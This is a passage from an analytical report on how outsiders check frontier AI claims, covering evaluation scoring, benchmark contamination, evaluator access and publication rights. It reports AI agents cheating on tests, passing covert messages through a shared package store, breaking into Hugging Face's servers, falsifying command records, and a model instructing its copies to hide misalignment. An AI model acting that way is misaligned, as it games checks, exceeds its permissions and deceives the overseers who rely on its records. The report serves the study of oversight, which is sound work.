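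When a developer publishes a model's reasoning, the amount matters more than the subject. A rival would need thousands of examples to train a model well, but outsiders could learn a lot about how the model behaves from thirty complete transcripts of safety tests. A developer could publish that many, with hazardous passages removed, and lose very little commercially. Someone else should choose the transcripts, or the developer should pick them at random, so that it can't select the ones that make its model look best.

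## What outsiders can check from published information alone

A reader can understand, reproduce or contradict a published claim, such as a test score, and each of these requires different details. Understanding a score means knowing what the model had to do and what the result implies. Reproducing it means running the same test and getting about the same result. Contradicting it takes evidence that it is wrong or misleading, such as a different result or a mistake in the developer's reasoning.

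| Published detail | To understand the score | To reproduce it | To contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules | Needed | Needed | Needed, because two rules can give two scores without either being wrong |
| Exact model version | Needed | Needed, and the developer must still offer it | Needed, unless the objection is to the test itself |
| Prompts and tools | An outline | Everything | Enough to rule them out as the cause of a different score |
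| Number of attempts | Needed | Needed | Can be enough alone, if the developer reported only its best try |
| Test questions | One or two examples | All of them | Often a few |
| Overlap between training data and test | Needed | Not needed | Can be enough alone |

Reproducing a score takes the most detail. A second team needs the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of each token is, and the maximum length of an answer, since a model whose answers are cut off will score badly. If the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a web browser, the team also needs the software that connected the model to those tools and the limits on its time or tokens.

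A reproducible score can still mislead, because a model that has memorised the answers to a test will get the same high score every time anyone runs the test. A score may also be correct even if someone fails to reproduce it. Epoch AI cast doubt on OpenAI's score for o3-mini by running the test itself, but it would have needed to know how OpenAI ran the test to explain the difference.

### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

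A scoring rule can greatly change a result, as it did when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in much less time than a person would.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used for grading. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. On 26 June, METR (2026) published three estimates, one for each way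 of scoring the cheating attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given, because the tasks cannot measure such long horizons reliably |

For example, suppose a model tries ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeded 30% of the time, so its horizon is shorter than these tasks. If the four cheating attempts are left out, it succeeded on three of six, or 50%, and its horizon is exactly this length. If cheating counts as success, it succeeded 70% of the time and its horizon is longer.

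Counting cheating as failure suits a customer who wants the work done properly, but it may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success may credit the model with skills it lacks. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval became so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

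METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A headline with only "11 hours" or only "270 hours" would have quoted METR accurately, but readers could not have checked it. If another team had then measured 60 hours, nobody could have told whether that team disagreed with METR or just treated cheating differently.

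Even a team that copied the scoring rule might get a different figure if it reworded the instructions or was worse at spotting cheating. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

### Hidden attempts on Chatbot Arena

A company that takes a test many times and reports only its best score can mislead readers without stating anything false. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) looked for this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that the AI industry and the press follow closely. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent.

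Singh and colleagues gathered records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested several versions of a model under anonymous labels and then published a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and no academic laboratory tested any.

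Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. Every score includes some luck, because it depends on what visitors happened to ask and how they voted. If a company measures N versions and gets scores s₁ to s_N, then on average the highest of them beats any one taken alone:

E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s_k], for N of at least 2 and any single version k.

To see the effect on the real site, the team submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model made by Cohere, the AI company where several of them worked. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

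The site's organisers disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. On the site's scale, a model with a 17-point lead wins only about 52% of contests against the other model. But their reply doesn't remove the problem, because a company that keeps the higher score and drops the lower one benefits from this noise.

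The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as visitors cast new votes. This addresses the part of the gain that comes from luck, since a version that scored well by chance is unlikely to be as lucky in new votes. But the company can still release the version that Arena voters liked best, which LMArena thinks is a benefit of the ranking.

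Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, complained that the organisers' first replies avoided the point about choosing the best score. He added that hiding the other scores removes useful evidence of how good each company is at building models. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena still lets every company test several versions, and it marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Only the company sees the scores of its unreleased versions.

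Readers of the published ranking could not have discovered all this. The organisers had told Singh and colleagues that some companies were testing versions in private, and the team then collected thousands of contests from the site to identify them. The team's connection to Cohere, which competes in the ranking, gave it useful access and an interest in the outcome. The team also noted that nothing guaranteed that the ranked version was the one customers could use.

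### Test answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source software projects, was for some time the industry's standard test of programming ability. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, which is then run against tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

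One reason was that many of the tests rejected correct answers. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). One test required a function named get_annotation, although the description never mentioned that name, so a model could fix the fault and still fail. Other tests checked for features the description hadn't asked for. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room for genuine improvement.

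The other reason was that models had been trained on some of the answers, since the problems and the original programmers' fixes were on the public internet. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a particular parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized when the software's developers introduced that parameter.

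OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem, over 15 turns each. GPT-5 could change its approach after each answer, and another model judged how much the answer revealed. All three models could recite details of some problems or their fixes. Gemini reproduced parts of one problem and its fix word for word when given only the problem's ID.

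OpenAI could investigate its rivals because outsiders had access to the problems, the fixes and the models. It could not tell how many points the memorised answers had added to anyone's score. That would take a search of each company's training data, and Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed the overlap between that data and tests. A model may also have learned something useful from an answer it fails to recite.

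OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, after finding fewer and milder cases of contamination in it. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken too. OpenAI now favours privately written tests, but outsiders cannot read the questions to check them for such faults.

### Grok's published system prompts

Published system prompts let outsiders change a suspected cause of a chatbot's behavior and see what happens, which a test score doesn't let them do. xAI began posting the system prompts of its chatbot Grok on GitHub, a website for sharing code, in May 2025. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to do so after someone bypassed its review process and changed the prompt.

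In July, users saw that a new prompt told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and they blamed the prompt for a shift to the right, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. The New York Times tested that kind of explanation, as The Decoder described in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The Times's journalists put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through xAI's interface for programmers. They used the prompts that xAI had published at different dates to recreate Grok's earlier behaviour.

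By 11 July the prompts had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses that ran without these prompts gave more neutral answers. The experiment is fairly good evidence that the prompts changed Grok's politics, and that xAI could not fully control the direction of the change.

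The published history of Grok's prompts was incomplete. In early July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed three lines in Grok's instructions, including one that said Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison (2025) noticed that this line was missing from the published history, which xAI was updating by hand. An outsider who relied on that history would have missed an instruction that xAI considered a cause.

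Grok 4, the new model that month, also looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as abortion and immigration. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) pointed out that the model's official instructions did not tell it to. Users could see the searches, but the explanation came from xAI. In the statement Willison quoted, the company said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis.

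Training can also change a model's answers when the prompt stays the same. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared conversations about abortion with Grok 3, from February 2026, and Grok 4.3, from July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first test question, but Grok 4.3 took a position with 34% of users who presented themselves as strongly liberal. Outsiders could measure this change but could not tell whether xAI had intended it. They also cannot repeat the Grok 3 tests, because xAI no longer offers that model.

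### Evaluation Cards

In June 2026 Reuel and colleagues proposed a way to show readers what is missing from a reported score. Their Evaluation Cards are pages on a public website that gathers results from developers, leaderboards and researchers and presents them in one format. The team based the design on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 people, including engineers and policy staff.

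Each card traces a score to its exact source. For example, GPT-5's claimed score of 0.994 on a mathematics test called MATH is its accuracy on the advanced section of a version called MATH-500, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis. The card then gives four signals, which show how little most reports include.

| Signal | Question it answers | What Reuel and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Does the report give the basic settings for running the test again? | 93.9% of results lacked the temperature and 95.6% lacked the maximum answer length |
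| Completeness | How much of a standard set of 28 items does the public record cover? | A median of 10.7% per test |
| Provenance | Did the developer or someone else report the score? | 98.2% of pairings of a model with a test had only one source |
| Comparability | Do scores from different set-ups and organisations agree? | Of 181 groups with scores from several organisations, 94 differed by more than the 5% threshold |

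Developers published less of the information needed to reproduce their scores than outsiders did. Both the developer and an outsider had reported a score for 180 pairings of a model with a test. The outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none. Every result for agents lacked a record of the test plan and the limits on the model.

A company chooses which tests to include in its system card and how to describe them. An Evaluation Card would put the company's score beside other people's scores for the same model and list the settings the company did not report. It also has a plain-language version for readers such as officials, who might read in a system card that a model scored 90% and not know that nobody else had run the test.

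Evaluation Cards would not replace system cards, which cover much more than test scores. They can't recover settings that nobody published, and Reuel and colleagues deliberately give no grades. Their 5% threshold for disagreement also doesn't account for chance, and two properly conducted runs of a 100-question test could easily differ by more than that. Nearly every score has only one source, so there would seldom be two scores to compare. The comparison would become more useful if developers published their settings and outsiders ran more of the same tests.

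### Grading the safety frameworks

Safety frameworks consist mostly of promises, so outsiders can judge how clear and complete those promises are before a company has to keep them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

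SaferAI researchers helped design the risk-management scheme that the criteria come from, so a low score may partly reflect disagreement about what a framework should contain. It is fairer to compare each company with what others had already promised. A company that adopted the best commitments across the 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the best commitments would have scored 75% and the median was 20%.

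Publication also let the researchers compare successive versions, and they found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Several judged their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry. The researchers gave a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores, so a company can point to the exact judgment it disputes.

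But the grades measure what companies wrote, and a careful company with a brief framework could score worse than a careless one with a polished document. Companies also used phrases such as "as appropriate" for serious decisions like pausing development. If a company promises to pause when appropriate and then carries on, outsiders can't show that it broke its promise. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but it is unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies some reason to keep the wording vague.

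### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Outsiders could not reproduce some results even if a developer published its whole method. If the developer tested a version without safeguards, the released product's safeguards will block many of the questions when a member of the public runs the same test. OpenAI, for example, gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one.

Outsiders can't tell from published documents whether anything was left out. A developer could publish twenty tests in full detail and omit the twenty-first, just as a company could omit its weaker scores on Chatbot Arena. To find the missing test, someone would have to look at the company's records or talk to its staff. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company kept a promise in its safety framework to review risky changes before making them, because the reviews are recorded only inside the company.

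The hardest claim to check is that a model behaves well. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved inside the company, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour, because that suggested OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR said it might worry more about a later model with far fewer incidents, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

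If one model's system card reports forty incidents and the next model's reports two, the newer model may behave better, or it may be better at evading the monitoring. The published count would look the same in both cases. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot show which is true, even when the evaluators have the kind of access it had. They would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

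## What evaluators with private access may see and publish

Outsiders need a company's permission to look for what its system card left out. Vetted evaluators get it through an agreement that also sets how long the work may last and what they may tell the public afterwards. In the autumn of 2026, evaluators and AI companies argued publicly about those terms.

### What documents leave out

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI companies still rely on public information and public products. They argue that this material rarely shows whether a test result holds in other settings or whether the company softened bad findings. Asking companies to publish more would only partly help, because many of the missing details are confidential for good reasons and take expertise to interpret. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research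 or Transluce, which test models, so they would benefit from more auditing, but they have also seen what the public documents omit.

If a system card reports that a company's monitoring catches 95% of a model's attempts to get around its permissions, an evaluator would want to know who wrote the attempts, what the missed ones had in common, and whether staff acted on the alerts. The best way to find out is to read the logs and try some new attempts. Developers accept part of this argument. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for external testing.

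Evaluators who test a model before its release often have too little time or can see too little of the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A hurried test can miss a dangerous ability, or exaggerate one if the evaluators have no time to rerun a surprising result.

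### Levels of access and levels of assurance

*Expanding External Access* proposes three levels of access, which combine what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. Evaluators now get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
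| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some of the model's internal values, such as log-probabilities | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | See all the internal values and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

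The levels are the paper's interpretation of the EU's Code of Practice, which tells developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. The code says appropriate may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and the paper matches these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. "Best practice" therefore means the least access of the three, so a company that advertises it may be offering little more than customer access to the model with the safeguards off.

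Evaluators need deeper access partly because harmful behaviour can be rare. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance that an evaluator sees none in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 50 times has a 95% chance of missing it, and needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can instead calculate the chance of a harmful answer in one exact wording by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting for the model to produce it. With white-box access, an evaluator can also retrain the model to check whether it is refusing to use knowledge that an attacker might recover.

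Deeper access also creates risks for the company. A dishonest evaluator could use a model without safeguards to carry out a cyberattack, and an honest one who works for several developers might carry know-how from one to another. *Expanding External Access* suggests controls that other industries already use, including accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, and reading rooms on the company's premises. Companies would need staff to run these controls, and people with the right experience may be busy.

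Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. At the lowest level, auditors take much of what the company says on trust, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. The group recommends AAL-1, which it considers the peak of current practice, for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It thinks AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally possible.

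An audit of this kind would cover the whole company. Auditors would examine models that only employees use, how the company divides its computing power, and records of safety decisions, and they would interview staff. Brundage and colleagues want this breadth because a well-behaved model can still cause harm if thieves steal it or managers ignore a warning. They would also attach conditions to each conclusion and withdraw it when those conditions no longer hold, since a company may change a model within days of the audit.

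### Testing a model without seeing it

Secure computing could ease the conflict between deep access and secrecy, at least for some tests. The company doesn't want the evaluator to copy the weights, and the evaluator doesn't want the company to see the questions, because the company could train the model on them. A secure enclave is a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. A test inside one could work like this:

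1. Both sides read the test program and agree on what it may output, such as a single score.
2. The processor loads the program and signs a digital fingerprint of it, which would be different if anyone had altered the program.
3. Each side checks the fingerprint. The company then sends the weights in encrypted form and the evaluator sends the questions, so that only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test, releases the score and erases everything else.

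The evaluator also needs to know that the company supplied the right model. The company could publish a fingerprint of the weights in advance, and the program could check that the weights it receives match. Proving that customers get the same model would take a similar check on the company's servers.

A zero-knowledge proof could do part of this job without an enclave. It is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could use one to prove that a score came from the weights it had fingerprinted, while keeping the weights on its own computers.

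*Expanding External Access* doubts that either tool is ready for routine use. Such methods probably need to become more efficient on very large computations, and enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Both also suit a fixed test better than an investigation, because an investigator who finds a strange log entry and wants to see the previous day's logs can't agree on every output beforehand. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system could summarise it for them. A summary would avoid showing them the material itself, but they would have to trust the AI.

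### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account of the incident and the investigators published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

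*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden flag, as in a capture-the-flag challenge. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but they shared a store of software packages. On 8 July, one agent worked out that it could leave messages for others by creating folders there.

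Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this message board. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected a second check, in which a scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had no such check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag. The agents organised large projects to fool the imaginary scorer, one of which led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

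On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords on the internet. The next day agents uploaded a malicious dataset that exposed files on one of the company's servers, then ran their own code there. About 700 agents took part. Most of the runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One of them reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it" and carried on. The investigators found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none that did.

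### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models and instructions involved, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, their collaboration, any attempts to conceal their actions, and whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI limited the investigators' work to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded message boards that agents had used during training since May, and agents' break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs, or how training had produced the behaviour.

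The team was supposed to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but made three visits totalling six days. Each visit changed what the team could say.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | What the team learned |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Too little to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The main kinds of message and how agents reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
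| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in all | The order of events, which agents wrote and read which messages, and that some agents had falsified their records |

After the first visit, Wijk and colleagues asked for a wider set of transcripts, but OpenAI said assembling it would take substantial extra time. During the second visit, they tested how much they were missing. They picked 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the team could find the agent that wrote the message in only three of those cases. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the team back and supplied a much fuller set.

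OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so the gaps may have been unintentional. But if the investigation had ended on 31 July as planned, the public would have received an independent report based on less than a third of the activity. With the final set, the team traced 93 of 100 random messages to the action that produced them, and estimated that it had a little over 90% of the activity. The rest was lost when the agents' computing environments reset or when the recordings ended early.

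On the third visit, the investigators also found that agents had falsified some records. An agent could take control of the system that carried out its commands, then appear to run one command while running another. The investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small experiments, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

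The investigators never got to question the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

Most transcripts were so long that the team relied on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues reported that it made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and might have lied to them without their noticing. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called this method unacceptable if models really are scheming together. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans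 deserves less confidence than the message count, because it rests on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts. The message count came from a search of the store, and the team read many of the messages itself.

### What OpenAI removed and what the investigators changed

Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. Citing intellectual property, it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed details about how it had trained and used the research model and how the resets worked, some figures on the scale of the tests, and part of some agents' names.

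OpenAI's feedback to Wijk and colleagues covered more than secrets, and in response they corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their text. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual mistakes in an audit but not influence its conclusions. A change of emphasis falls somewhere between the two, and readers can't judge these changes without seeing the drafts.

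METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 of free computing on OpenAI's models, and its work depends on good relations with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they were aware a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Most evaluators probably face the same pressure and few describe it, so it would be unfair to treat the admission as proof that the report is lenient.

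The report is still much more informative than anything outsiders could have produced from public material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) correctly called it "not exactly a complete study", but readers know how incomplete it is mainly because the investigators told them.

### The fight over publication rights

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". On 29 September the White House presented the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which major AI companies signed. It encouraged them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but left open who would pay, how much the evaluators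 would see and to whom they would report, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A company could therefore comply with the accord and still control what its evaluators publish.

On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that the companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had shifted by 8 October. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They had discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

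Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but that it would remove confidential information and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

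Reuters' sources were anonymous, but there is public evidence that OpenAI had used such control before. When METR published its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it noted that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the post. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause is mostly an ordinary protection for trade secrets. But the way a company trained a model, for example, can be both a trade secret and the explanation for the model's bad behaviour, so whoever defines "confidential" can decide much of what the public learns about risk.

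METR published its own conditions on 14 October. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and let them disclose any redactions or limits on their access.

### The terms agreed since October

The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* described three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle get more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights to the middle tier but much deeper access.

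On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. The table shows what evaluators at the two companies may see and publish, as far as the terms are public.

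| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, without a veto; it can publicly question redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Material for a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in the August risk report | What Anthropic approves |
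| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff, for four months | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Selected models, tests of model behaviour and safety documents, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

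Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators employee-like access, but critics said OpenAI's terms fell short of that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that the projects are short, that the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, complained that OpenAI can choose which employees the Apollo team talks to.

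Apollo's terms are still better than the control Reuters described in early October. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, and its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess. It may use an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from mistaken remarks, but a worried employee's account might not reach the public without other evidence.

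Employees may already hesitate to speak to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn on the grounds that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't settle who is right. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Evaluators working inside a company learn much less if its employees won't talk to them.

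Anthropic's tiers put a different pressure on new evaluators, who need approval to publish and depend on Anthropic to promote them. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review. An evaluator hoping for promotion has a reason to soften its criticism, although a company also has a fair reason not to trust a new evaluator with its most valuable secrets.

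### Public verdicts on redactions

A reviewer who has read the full text can tell the public whether the missing passages matter without revealing them. Wijk and colleagues state on the front of their report that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a bracketed note inside, they say that OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. Readers who want to know why the agents behaved as they did can therefore see that part of the evidence is missing.

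A reviewer's right to say publicly whether redactions were important gives the company a reason to redact less. If the company removes an embarrassing but harmless fact, the reviewer may announce that the redaction was important, which could look worse than the fact itself. The right also lets the company protect real secrets without readers assuming the worst. Anthropic's agreement with METR includes a version of this right, as do Apollo's terms with OpenAI and the framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026.

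Such a statement covers only what the reviewer has seen. When Wijk and colleagues wrote their first two drafts, the biggest gap in their evidence was the transcripts that OpenAI hadn't yet given them. They found this gap by tracing a random sample of messages, and no opinion on redactions would have revealed it. A reviewer therefore needs to report on whether the evidence is complete, as well as on the redactions, and needs enough access to check.

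A reviewer who objects to a redaction can say publicly that it matters but can't explain why. The public then knows that something is wrong without knowing whether to stop using the model, demand an inquiry or wait. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the unredacted report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, rather than publishing it. Someone with the power to act could then read the reasons.

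The remedy also depends on the reviewer's independence, because a reviewer who judges the redactions may hope to be invited back, as METR's investigators admitted. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring evaluators to disclose their financial ties to the company, setting standard terms so that companies can't seek out lenient auditors, and imposing a waiting period before people move between AI companies and auditing jobs. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

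## Whether informing officials can replace informing the public

A regulator that receives an unredacted report can act on passages the public never sees, but only if it reads them and is willing to act. Several laws now depend on regulators doing both. They require developers to publish some facts about their models and to send others to an agency that must keep them secret. The US federal government became much more secretive during 2026, when its officials kept testing unreleased models but stopped publishing what they found.

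### California's SB 53

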